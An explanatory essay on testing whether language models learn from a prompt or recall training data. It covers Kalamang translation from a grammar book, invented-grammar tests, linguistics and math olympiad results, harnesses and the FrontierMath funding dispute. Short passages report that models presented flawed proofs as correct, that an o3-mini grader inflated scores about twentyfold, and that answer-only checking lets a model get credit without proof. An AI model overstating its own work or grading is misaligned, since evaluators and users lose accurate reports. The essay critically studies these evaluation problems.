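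A high score on an altered task is easier to interpret than a drop. It rules out recall of the usual answers, because a table of base-ten sums cannot supply base-nine ones. The model may still have practiced the altered rule in training, and Wu and colleagues never assumed that base nine was missing from the training data. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) takes the drops as evidence that models extrapolate from their training data in a direction set by the prompt. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores also fit that view, unless the view's defenders say in advance how far such extrapolation can reach. An altered task also cannot show that a model has had a new idea, because the researcher keeps the required skill the same.

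## Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in Indonesia, just off western New Guinea. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a translation test for it called Machine Translation from One Book, or MTOB. Unlike altered tasks, which start from something the training data surely covered, MTOB uses a language the data barely covered. The tester puts a description of the language into the prompt, so a model that translates well should have learned to do so from the prompt, by in-context learning.

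*True Zero-shot MT* (2024), an issue of the researcher Sebastian Ruder's newsletter, estimates that about 5,500 of some 7,000 languages have little or no presence online. Kalamang is one of them, and it suited a test of translation from a grammar book for other reasons too. It has no close relative with many speakers, so a model cannot rely on its knowledge of a similar language, and it uses the Latin alphabet. The linguist Eline Visser had published a dictionary and a long reference grammar, and the Kalamang-speaking community gave permission for the research.

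The materials were the grammar, a word list and about 400 sentences with translations. Tanzer also learned Kalamang from them, to provide a human score for comparison. According to Ruder, Tanzer spent more than ten hours reading the grammar and then worked on the test over several weeks, with the sentence pairs and the internet for reference.

MTOB scores translations with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. Tanzer scored 51.6 into English and 57.0 into Kalamang. The best language models scored 44.7 and 45.8, but no model at the time could process the whole book at once.

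Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, could translate Kalamang using a grammar book. According to Computer Weekly, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, reported that its translations into English scored 4.36 out of 6 after it was given a 573-page grammar and a word list. For translation into Kalamang, Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes Google's technical report, which rated the model at "a similar level to a person learning from the same content".

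Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) objected to this comparison in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The learner whose translations were compared with the model's also rated the translations, and was not fluent in Kalamang. The learner could also have picked up more of the language from the test sentences. The test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction.

### Examples and explanations

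Aycock and colleagues mainly wanted to know which part of the book the model was using. A reference grammar contains both explanations and example sentences, and either could help a translator. This example from Visser's grammar means "He gathered the village people":

| Kalamang | ma | sontum | leng-et=at | merengguen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | he | person | village-NOMINALISER=OBJECT | gather |

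The gloss gives the meaning or function of each piece of a word. From this example alone, a reader can learn several words and see that the verb comes last and that *-at* marks the object. The same ending appears in another example, *bal se sorat koraru*, "The dog has bitten the fish", where *sor* means "fish". By copying the pattern, the reader could guess that "The dog has bitten the villager" is *bal se lengetat koraru*.

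In the accompanying explanation, Visser writes that *-et* turns *leng*, "village", into *lenget*, "villager", and that *-at* attaches to the last part of the object phrase, after any suffix such as *-et*. Without this explanation, a reader would have to compare examples to work out where to put *-at* when the object has several words, as it does in the table.

Aycock and colleagues divided the whole book this way. The examples and pairs of translated words and phrases came to about 18,000 words and included some 1,200 sentences, while the explanations came to about 81,000 words. They gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than the one in Google's announcement, and combined MTOB's test sentences into one set of 100. They scored the results with chrF++, which also counts matching words, so their figures are not directly comparable with MTOB's.

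| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only, as printed | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences in a uniform format, with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Example sentences in a uniform format, without glosses | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| A few matching example sentences for each word to translate | 38.9 | 33.4 |

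The book's examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored only 0.7 points higher than the neatly formatted sentences with glosses. The explanations, which make up four-fifths of the book, did no better on their own than a plain word list. The most effective prompt for translation into Kalamang was a selection of relevant sentences totaling fewer than 900 words on average.

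None of these scores indicates good translation. Gemini scored far higher on the same test sentences in Dutch, German, French and Spanish. The Kalamang test sentence *Ma kaleuna ning* means "He has a kidney disease". Gemini translated it as "You are very kind" with no material and as "He/She is not going" with the explanations. It came close with the examples, writing "He is sick", but with the whole book it wrote "He/She is not sick".

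Aycock and colleagues argue that the main benefit of any prompt is the vocabulary it contains. Across 17 prompts, the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English. They conclude that the grammar book's explanations add nothing significant beyond the extra words they contain.

Vocabulary cannot fully explain these results, though. The word list contained 54% of the Kalamang words in the test and the whole book only 46%, yet translations made with the book scored five points higher. Removing the glosses from the formatted sentences lowered the score for translation into Kalamang by seven points, even though the version without glosses contained more of the test's words in their complete form. A gloss is a small piece of grammatical analysis, so the model may have benefited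 from the grammar in Visser's examples even if it made little use of Visser's explanations.

### A small translation model and two grammar tests

The researchers also fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's sentence pairs, without glosses or explanations. This took an hour on a single graphics processor. NLLB then scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book, though it was almost six points behind when translating into English. Since NLLB was trained without the book's grammatical explanations, a score of 34 into Kalamang is not evidence that a model has used them.

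The explanations did not help with better-known languages either. For Nepali and Guarani, the researchers used a standard test of 1,012 sentences. A grammar of Nepali made almost no difference to Gemini, which already translated the language fairly well. A grammar of Guarani lowered Gemini's score for translating into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, and the explanations alone lowered it to 19.3.

Grammatical information was more useful in two direct tests of grammar. In one, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a version with some or all of its words rearranged. In the other, it had to gloss a sentence. For both tests, the researchers replaced Visser's explanations with a list of standard facts about the language, such as its lack of a definite article. This list, combined with the book's examples, gave the best overall results on the first test and the highest accuracy on the second.

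The advantage over the examples alone was small, at most about three percentage points on the rearranged sentences. On glosses, Gemini got 46.1% of the word pieces right with the list and examples, 45.4% with the examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. These results suggest the form of the grammatical information matters, but they are weak evidence that the model could apply it.

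### What Gemini had learned

Gemini 1.5 Flash learned something from the prompt. Its score for translating into English rose from 12.7 to 34.7 when it received the translated example sentences, and its translations went from irrelevant to partly right. It applied a familiar technique, matching words and patterns across those sentences, to new material. But the original claim was more impressive, because a person who learns from a grammar book can use a general statement about grammar to form a sentence unlike any of the examples. The experiment gives no good evidence that Gemini did that.

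It also doesn't show that language models in general can't do it. Aycock and colleagues could afford to test only one model that could process the whole book, and they had no fluent speaker to judge the translations. They cite earlier research in which two systems had to differ by about three chrF points before more than 90% of people agreed on which was better. The gap of seven or eight points between the printed examples and the explanations is well above that threshold, but the whole book gained only 0.7 points over the glossed sentences, so a test this small could have missed a modest benefit from the explanations.

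Other researchers have since used MTOB mostly to study how a model can store a long text. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model quiz itself about sections of the Kalamang textbook, then trained a small add-on memory on the resulting conversations. With this memory, the model scored 11.0 chrF points higher when translating into English than it did with roughly the first quarter of the textbook in its prompt, which was all that fitted. Its score only matched the one it got with a well-chosen selection from the book in its prompt. In *SIEVE*, Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026) instead trained the material into a model's weights. They describe MTOB as testing memorisation more than reasoning that combines several rules.

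### Rules without any examples

Researchers can test whether a model follows grammatical rules by removing all the examples. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) did this with pairs of invented languages in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*. Each pair shares one grammar, and its rules give the two languages' versions side by side.

The paper illustrates the format with English and Japanese. Under one rule, a verb phrase is a verb followed by its object in English, and the object followed by the verb in Japanese. Other rules match "I" with *watashi wa*, "the box" with *hako wo* and "open" with *akemasu*. Together, these rules turn "I open the box" into *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. The experiment instead used two languages whose words were all made up by a program, so neither could have been in the training data. The model received the rules and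 one sentence to translate, and a translation counted as correct only if it matched the grammar's answer exactly.

OpenAI's GPT-5 was almost perfect on the shortest sentences and smallest grammars. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of rules towards the several thousand that a human language needs, and noticeably on sentences of more than 20 words. Changing the order of subject, verb and object made almost no difference, even when the translation had to use object-verb-subject order, which fewer than 1% of the world's languages have. GPT-5 could therefore follow a rule for a word order it had rarely seen used.

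The writing system mattered much more. GPT-5 translated best into the Latin alphabet, worse into Cyrillic and worse still into Hebrew letters. When the Hebrew included vowel marks, it got nothing right at any grammar size or sentence length, although the grammatical rules were no harder. Its most common errors overall were choosing the wrong word from the target language, leaving a word untranslated or omitting one. Petty and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is keeping track of many rules and applying them correctly, rather than reordering the words. The failures in Hebrew fit the evidence from ciphers that models do worse when the correct output is an unusual sequence of characters.

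Petty and colleagues present the results as a correction to Aycock and colleagues, since GPT-5 could translate without any example sentences. But the two experiments differed in vocabulary as well as in the model. The invented grammars listed every word the model needed with its exact equivalent, while the explanations in the Kalamang book contained only 35% of the Kalamang words in the test. Aycock and colleagues tried adding the full word list to the whole book, but not to the explanations without the examples. A low score with the explanations alone could therefore reflect missing vocabulary rather than a failure to understand grammar.

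The invented languages are also much tidier than real ones, since nothing in them is ambiguous and every word has an equivalent. Petty and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on one part of the skill. Formal rules of this kind are standard in computer science, so the notation probably appeared many times in GPT-5's training data. A linguist's account of Kalamang is harder to apply because the reader must first work out the rules from the prose.

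Earlier models struggled even with formal rules. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a string of symbols obeyed an invented grammar given in the prompt. In spring 2025, all the models tested, including OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, did little better than guessing on the larger grammars. A correct method would require longer reasoning on harder problems, but the models' reasoning did not lengthen as needed and sometimes became shorter.

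The experiment with invented languages also casts doubt on the Kalamang scores. Measures of text overlap, including chrF++, made its translations look much more accurate than they were. Without a fluent judge, the Kalamang results rest entirely on such measures.

### Checking what a model already knows

Kalamang has few speakers, but it may still be in the training data. Visser's grammar and dictionary are openly available, and Aycock and colleagues acknowledge that the test sentences have been online since November 2020. They argue that Gemini scored so poorly when given no Kalamang material that it hardly matters whether the model had seen the sentences.

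In 2024, a user reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had learned Circassian, a language of the Caucasus, from a prompt, but withdrew the claim after discovering that the model had already learned the language in training. Testing a model without the material can reveal such prior learning, but only if the model actually attempts the task. Aycock and colleagues told Gemini to guess if it was unsure and not to say that it did not speak Kalamang.

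Gemini responded with fluent sentences that had almost nothing to do with the originals, such as "The Kalamang people are very strong". The scores were 11.0 and 12.7 rather than zero because even unrelated sentences share some sequences of letters with the right answer. The result makes it unlikely that Gemini had memorised the translations, though it could have picked up traces of the language that helped only when it also had the book.

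This reassurance applies only to the models that Aycock and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the small Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. Kalamang text has had more chances to enter the training data of later models, partly because MTOB attracted attention. Aycock and colleagues' paper itself prints seven of the test sentences with their translations. A high score from a current model would mean little unless the same model were also tested without the reference material.

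Another precaution is to disguise the language. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which contestants work out how an unfamiliar language works from a few examples. The researchers removed the languages' names and systematically replaced their letters, preserving the patterns a solver needs. In Turkish, for instance, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*, so the new spelling may exchange one pair of vowels for another but must keep each pair together.

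The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but none scored above 48% on the disguised ones. Some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar spelling, so the researchers also tested 172 people on six of the easier problems. People who received a disguised version scored 5.7 points lower than those who received the original, and reasoning models dropped by a similar 5.8 points on the same problems.

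The models' scores fell much more on languages they knew well, by an average of 59 points on a Japanese problem and on a Finnish one. GPT-4o could translate "A doctor went to Wales" correctly even when the researchers withheld the information needed to solve a Welsh problem. A similar drop occurred on five problems that the competition had not yet published online, so memorised answers cannot be the only cause. The models were also using their knowledge of the languages, which a search for leaked test questions would not detect. Anyone rerunning MTOB on a current model could guard against this by respelling Kalamang consistently in the book and the test.

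### The 2026 linguistics olympiad

The newest test of this kind used problems that no model could have seen. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the five individual problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, held in Bucharest in July. The problems concerned Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye, Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo, all languages with very little text online. Members of the olympiad's jury marked the answers using the same scheme as for the contestants, without knowing which model wrote each one.

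Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, which would have placed it fourth; the lowest gold medalist scored 70.0. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. The jury gave marks for stating each language's rules as well as for the answers, so a model could not reach these scores just by imitating the example sentences. A model that relies on examples, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did with Kalamang, may therefore still be working out a grammar from them.

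The jury still found the models' explanations less coherent than those of good contestants. The models sometimes contradicted themselves about the same pattern, partly because the researchers had asked for a separate explanation with each task. No model identified the *-a-* that appears in Komnzo sentences about the more distant past, though some contestants did. The jury also scored the weakest systems about 13 points lower than the automatic scoring had, which is another reason to distrust overlap scores for poor translations.

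Sánchez and colleagues tested how much information the models already had about the five languages. In four-way multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give 25%, nine large models correctly answered 73–94% of questions about the languages and 38–75% of questions about their words. Some of the correct answers about words may have come from how the words looked. Still, a recent model can clearly have some information about a language that has very little text online.

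The researchers then removed the languages' names and background information from the problems. The scores of seven models changed by between −11.7 and +7.4 points, and no change was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that prior knowledge helped little. But the uncertainty was large, and a loss of up to 15 points could not be ruled out for Claude Opus 4.8. The problems also kept the original words, so a model that recognised them could still have used prior knowledge.

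This type of problem was certainly familiar to the models. Past olympiad problems are public, and human contestants most often prepare by working through them. The models had to work out the rules of languages they had little information about, but their training data probably included many examples of how people solve such puzzles.

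## Olympiad problems written after training

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six new problems every July. School students from more than 100 countries sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. They must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

Each year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems are newer than the training cutoff of any model released before the contest, and the organisers keep them secret until the students sit the exam. The organisers also reject proposals that are too similar to known problems. For these reasons, Huang and Yang (2025) argue in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* that solving IMO problems takes original insight rather than retrieval from training data.

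Organizers of other contests take less care to ensure that their problems are new. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US qualifying contest, asks for numbers instead of proofs. Huang and Yang report that eight of its 30 questions in 2025 had close analogues already online. The first question asked for the sum of all bases above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Nine times the first is 56 more than the second, so b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves only b = 21 and b = 49. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos found an older Quora post that posed the same problem with the numbers already converted, asking in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7.

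The IMO's screening is meant to catch duplicates like this one, but problem-setters still draw on a common stock of techniques. In geometry, a computer can use that stock to produce acceptable contest problems. Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) describes TongGeometry, a system that both finds and solves problems. Three of its problems appeared in 2024 contests in China and the United States. A developer who trains a model on many machine-made problems could therefore include a near-duplicate of a future contest problem without any leak.

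### From silver to full marks

Google DeepMind tried two systems on the 2024 problems. AlphaProof used a language model to propose proofs in Lean, which checked them. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program that deduces facts about a figure. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into formal language by hand. According to a DeepMind statement that Willison quotes, the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

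AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variations of a problem, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted until it could prove the original. By the time it solved a problem, its training data included near-duplicates of that problem. AlphaProof had found the proofs itself, so this was not ordinary contamination, but its score does not show what the model could have done with its weights at the start of the contest.

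Models that wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose were still far behind. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). Each model tried each problem four times, and two judges with olympiad experience graded the solutions to each problem on the IMO's seven-point scale. Seven models scored below 5%. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.9 points out of 42, and only one of the seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks.

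At the time, the best models did about as well as top students in contests that ask only for a number. Petrov and colleagues trace some of the errors to training that rewards a correct final answer. In one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number met the condition but gave only 2 as its answer, apparently because training had led it to give a single number for every problem. The models almost always presented their solutions as correct. When o3-mini graded the solutions, it raised some scores about twentyfold.

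Newer models soon did better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the problems were public, scored about 25%. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 30%, but it came out in May, so the problems could have been in its training data. That same month, Google announced that a version of Gemini called Deep Think had solved one of the harder problems.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35, the minimum for gold, at the IMO. Their experimental models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. The models wrote their proofs in prose, within the students' time limits, and without tools or internet access. According to Scientific American, 26 of the 630 students scored higher.

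Three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that IMO coordinators graded Google's, and that only Google had officially entered. In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the contest's graders disputes the status of Google's grading, arguing that consulting a few coordinators is not the same as grading through the contest's full official channels. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, no formal rules governed the participation of AI systems that year. Both companies published their proofs, so mathematicians could check them, and the dispute was about procedure rather than errors.

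By 2026 the organisers had set clearer conditions, giving companies the problems only after the students had finished and imposing a deadline for submissions. The Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu) said that human intervention was forbidden during the test and that it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company's model, dots-note-3.0, scored 42, which is full marks. Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia. Seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

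Other perfect scores came from tests outside the contest. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported a score of 42 for each. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) used formal-language versions of the problems. With the paper's harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 each solved all six.

NVIDIA's Nemotron system scored lower but is much better documented. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that official IMO graders gave it 30 points, one more than the gold cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The researchers released the submitted proofs, the code and the data they used to specialise the models for proofs.

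Gold-level performance also became cheap. The software company Cline ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems and had the proofs graded blind. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 at a cost of 12 cents.

### Two problems from 2025

The solved problem that was hardest for people in 2025 was Problem 3. It concerns functions f from positive integers to positive integers for which f(a) always divides

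bᵃ − f(b)^f(a)

whatever positive integers a and b are. The task is to find the smallest number c such that f(n) is never more than cn. The answer is 4.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) outlines a solution by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The main technique is to substitute well-chosen numbers for a and b:

1. Set both a and b equal to n. Since f(n) divides any power of itself, it must also divide nⁿ.
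2. Try prime numbers. This leads to two cases. Either f(n) = n for every n, so f(n) is certainly no more than 4n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
3. In the second case, suppose that an odd prime r divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that r divides rⁿ − 1. But r divides rⁿ, so it cannot also divide the number just below it. No odd prime divides f(n), and f(n) must be a power of 2.
4. Set a = n and b = 3. Since f(3) = 1, f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1. If n is even, the largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n. If n is odd, step 1 makes f(n) odd, so it is 1.
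5. Find a function that reaches the limit. One is f(n) = 1 for odd n, f(4) = 16, and f(n) = 2 for all other even n.

Olympiad students learn all these techniques, including the rule about powers of 2 in step 4. The problem also contains clues about what to try. Substitution is natural to try when a condition holds for all a and b, and primes are natural to try when a condition is about divisibility. The published AI proofs followed almost the same path as Chen's. In the terms of the roses example, the model had to choose and combine known techniques, but each step gave a clue to the next.

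Problem 6 asks about a grid of 2025 rows and 2025 columns. The solver must place rectangular tiles, without overlaps, so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. How few tiles are enough? The obvious arrangement leaves the diagonal uncovered and fills each row or column on either side of it with a strip. On a four-by-four grid this takes six tiles. The following arrangement takes five, labelled A to E:

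| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | gap | B | B |
| Row 2 | A | C | C | gap |
| Row 3 | gap | C | C | D |
| Row 4 | E | E | gap | D |

On the full grid, the diagonal arrangement needs 4,048 tiles, but a larger version of this pinwheel pattern needs only 2,112. The pattern fits exactly because 2025 is 45 × 45.

The solver must then prove that no arrangement does better. Going through the columns from left to right, the solver writes down the row of each gap, which gives a list of 2025 different numbers. A well-known theorem of Erdős and Szekeres implies that the lengths of the longest rising sequence and the longest falling sequence that can be picked out of this list have a product of at least 2025, so they add up to at least 90. The solver can use the two sequences to mark at least 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112 squares next to the gaps, chosen so that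 no tile can cover two of them. Every arrangement therefore needs at least 2,112 tiles.

This proof also relies on a known theorem, but nothing in the problem mentions rising or falling sequences. The solver has to find an unexpected arrangement, connect it to the theorem and devise the marking scheme. Problem 3 required nothing comparable. Epoch AI infers from the lack of partial credit that no language model found the correct number for this problem. Of the 630 students, six solved it completely and 569 scored zero, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

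Epoch AI concluded that the 2025 medals provided little evidence about new abilities, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones that AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. The clearest gain was in reliability, because the models could submit only one solution to each problem and all five of their proofs were complete.

The perfect scores of 2026 are stronger evidence, but they don't show that the same systems could have solved Problem 6 from 2025, since the contest's difficulty varies a lot from year to year. No one can now test this properly on a recent model, because solutions to that problem have been online since July 2025.

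### Test conditions and harnesses

After the 2025 announcements, Tao warned on Mastodon that an AI system's apparent ability depends heavily on how people test it. He imagined a human team whose leader gives the students days instead of hours, lets them work together, offers hints and submits only their best solution. Students who would normally miss a bronze medal might then reach gold. The mathematician Emily Riehl makes a similar point in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Models often produce many solutions and choose one to submit, and Riehl compares this to having several students work separately and submitting only the best attempt.

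Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed Google's score and praised the clarity of its proofs. But he said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. The companies' statements are therefore the only evidence on these points. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes Google's disclosure that it had helped Gemini by giving it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on approaching IMO problems.

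Huang and Yang showed how much a harness could improve the results of models that were already public. Their harness prompts a model to write a solution and then improve it. The same model, given different instructions, checks the solution and lists errors and gaps, which the harness sends back for another revision. This cycle repeats, and the harness accepts a solution only if it passes all of five separate checks. With this harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. In a separate evaluation by MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, the same models had earned between 21% and 38% of the points, even though each model selected the best of its 32 attempts at each problem.

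The comparison has weaknesses. Huang and Yang ran their procedure "some number of times", so their models may have used far more computing than MathArena's. GPT-5 also came out after the contest, so its training data may have included the problems. The researchers answer that any contamination would have raised its score in both tests.

Critics also objected to the hints in the first version of Huang and Yang's paper, which suggested induction for Problem 1 and coordinate geometry for Problem 2. They argued that choosing a method is part of solving the problem. Huang and Yang replied that the hints were general, and that a system with more computing power could try the standard methods in turn.

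The hint for Problem 1 was still useful. The problem asks how n lines can cover a triangular array of points. In Chen's solution, when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, and removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Induction repeats this step until only a simple case remains. The hint suggested induction, but the model still had to find and prove that one line must run along a side. The later version of the paper includes a general prompt for a rigorous proof, with no suggested method for any particular problem.

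The best answer to the complaint about hints is a test on another contest. MathArena ran the harness with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The contest took place after Huang and Yang had published their code, so they could not have fitted the code to its problems. The harness scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone, and would have placed third among 434 human contestants.

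The broader objection is that the harness, rather than the model, deserves the credit. In this case the harness mostly provided more time for reasoning and checking. Gemini could generate at most 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning at a time, and it almost always used them all on its first attempt. Each later step let it generate more. This extra reasoning matters when comparing a model with a student who has nine hours, but it has little bearing on whether the solution was in the training data.

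Experiments on the 2026 problems show that a harness can still make a large difference to scores. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) compared each provider's own coding agent with their harness, AutoFyn, which starts each round in a fresh session and looks for counterexamples to claims in a proof. The table gives total scores out of 42. Scores for the last three models are averages of three runs.

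| Model | Provider's coding agent | AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |

GLM 5.2 scored higher with the AutoFyn harness than Claude Opus 4.8 did in its provider's agent, so a score is hard to interpret without a description of the harness. AutoFyn helped the three weaker models on other problems, but they did not solve Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs, while Claude Fable 5 solved it in both harnesses.

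This experiment can't show what a model would do alone, because a coding agent also puts a harness around the model. The two systems also differed in time, tools and access to reference material, and Hasan and colleagues do not separate the effects of these differences. A later section covers experiments that remove one part of a system at a time.

The Nemotron system, an example of an extensive olympiad harness, began with 384 attempts at each problem, using three versions of the model and eight prompts. It accepted a proof only if the proof received full marks in all 16 checks. If none passed, it revised the most promising attempts and tried again. Finding and checking the six submitted proofs took about 700 million tokens. A student could not work this way, but the harness received no mathematical help from people or outside tools during the contest.

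When the contest ended, Nemotron's own verifier estimated a score of about 32 points, as did a jury of three models from other companies that Moshkov and colleagues consulted afterwards. The official score was 30. Both estimates were too high because they gave too much credit to flawed proofs of Problems 3 and 6. Scores that rest on AI grading alone may therefore be slightly too high on the hardest problems.

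### New problems and familiar skills

Many systems have now solved IMO problems that nobody outside the contest had seen when the systems' weights were fixed. They wrote complete proofs, so lucky guesses would have earned them almost no marks. Retrieval of stored solutions cannot account for this, because near-duplicates of almost every problem would have had to escape the organisers' screening two years in a row.

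Recombination of practised techniques remains a good explanation, and Problem 3 of 2025 fits it closely. Nemotron's training shows how much practice a model can get. For one of the three versions, the researchers took about 16,000 hard problems from a collection based on Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, and had another model write and check proofs. This produced about 415,000 training examples, including revisions of failed proofs as well as successful ones. Human medallists prepare in a similar way, though with far fewer problems, and few people would say they are only reciting from memory.

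A contest also gives the solver information that a researcher lacks: someone has already found a solution, it uses only pre-university mathematics, and a talented student can write it down within a few hours. The solver can therefore rule out any approach that needs advanced theory or hundreds of pages. Riehl points out that a research problem may take nine years rather than nine hours, and quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, who says that when he arrived at Cambridge as a student with an IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".

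## Secret questions: the FrontierMath benchmark

An olympiad problem loses its value as a test once solutions appear online, but testers can reuse unpublished questions on each new model. Epoch AI built its FrontierMath benchmark from unpublished questions. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced hundreds of new problems by more than 60 mathematicians, covering most branches of modern mathematics.

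Every answer is a whole number or another exact mathematical object, such as a matrix, so a program can check it. Reviewers looked for shortcuts, and the problems were meant to give a solver less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. In the first tests, six leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could write and run code while they worked, but none solved more than 2% of the problems.

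The benchmark later grew to 350 questions, of which Epoch AI published twelve as samples. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to problems for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 problems are research-level and can take experts weeks.

### A sample question

A public sample in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* asks for a polynomial p of degree 19 for which the equation p(x) = p(y) describes a curve with at least three separate components, not all of them straight lines. Its leading term must be x¹⁹, and it must contain only odd powers of x, have real coefficients and include the term −19x. The solver submits the value of p(19).

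For most polynomials, the curve has only two components, the line x = y and the rest of the curve. The polynomial x¹⁹ has more, but they are all straight lines. Chebyshev polynomials can give more than two components that are not all lines. These polynomials express the cosine of a multiple of an angle in terms of the cosine of the angle. The fifth, suitably scaled, is x⁵ − 5x³ + 5x, and its curve consists of a line and two ellipses. The nineteenth, scaled the same way, includes the term −19x, and its curve consists of a line and nine ellipses.

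To find p(19), start with 2 and 19, then get each new number by multiplying the last one by 19 and subtracting the one before it. This gives 359, then 6,802, and eventually

p(19) = 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

Proving that no other polynomial meets the conditions is harder and requires theorems about groups of permutations. But the program checks only the number. Nobody would guess all 25 digits by luck, yet a model that recalls the Chebyshev polynomials and tries the right one gets full credit without proving anything.

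### The dispute over OpenAI's access

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI first disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark the same day, in an acknowledgement added to its paper. In January, a contractor on the project complained online that many of the contributing mathematicians had not been told about this support. They had promised to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

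Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. It had access to the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of 50 questions, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, but the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI admitted that it had not done so systematically.

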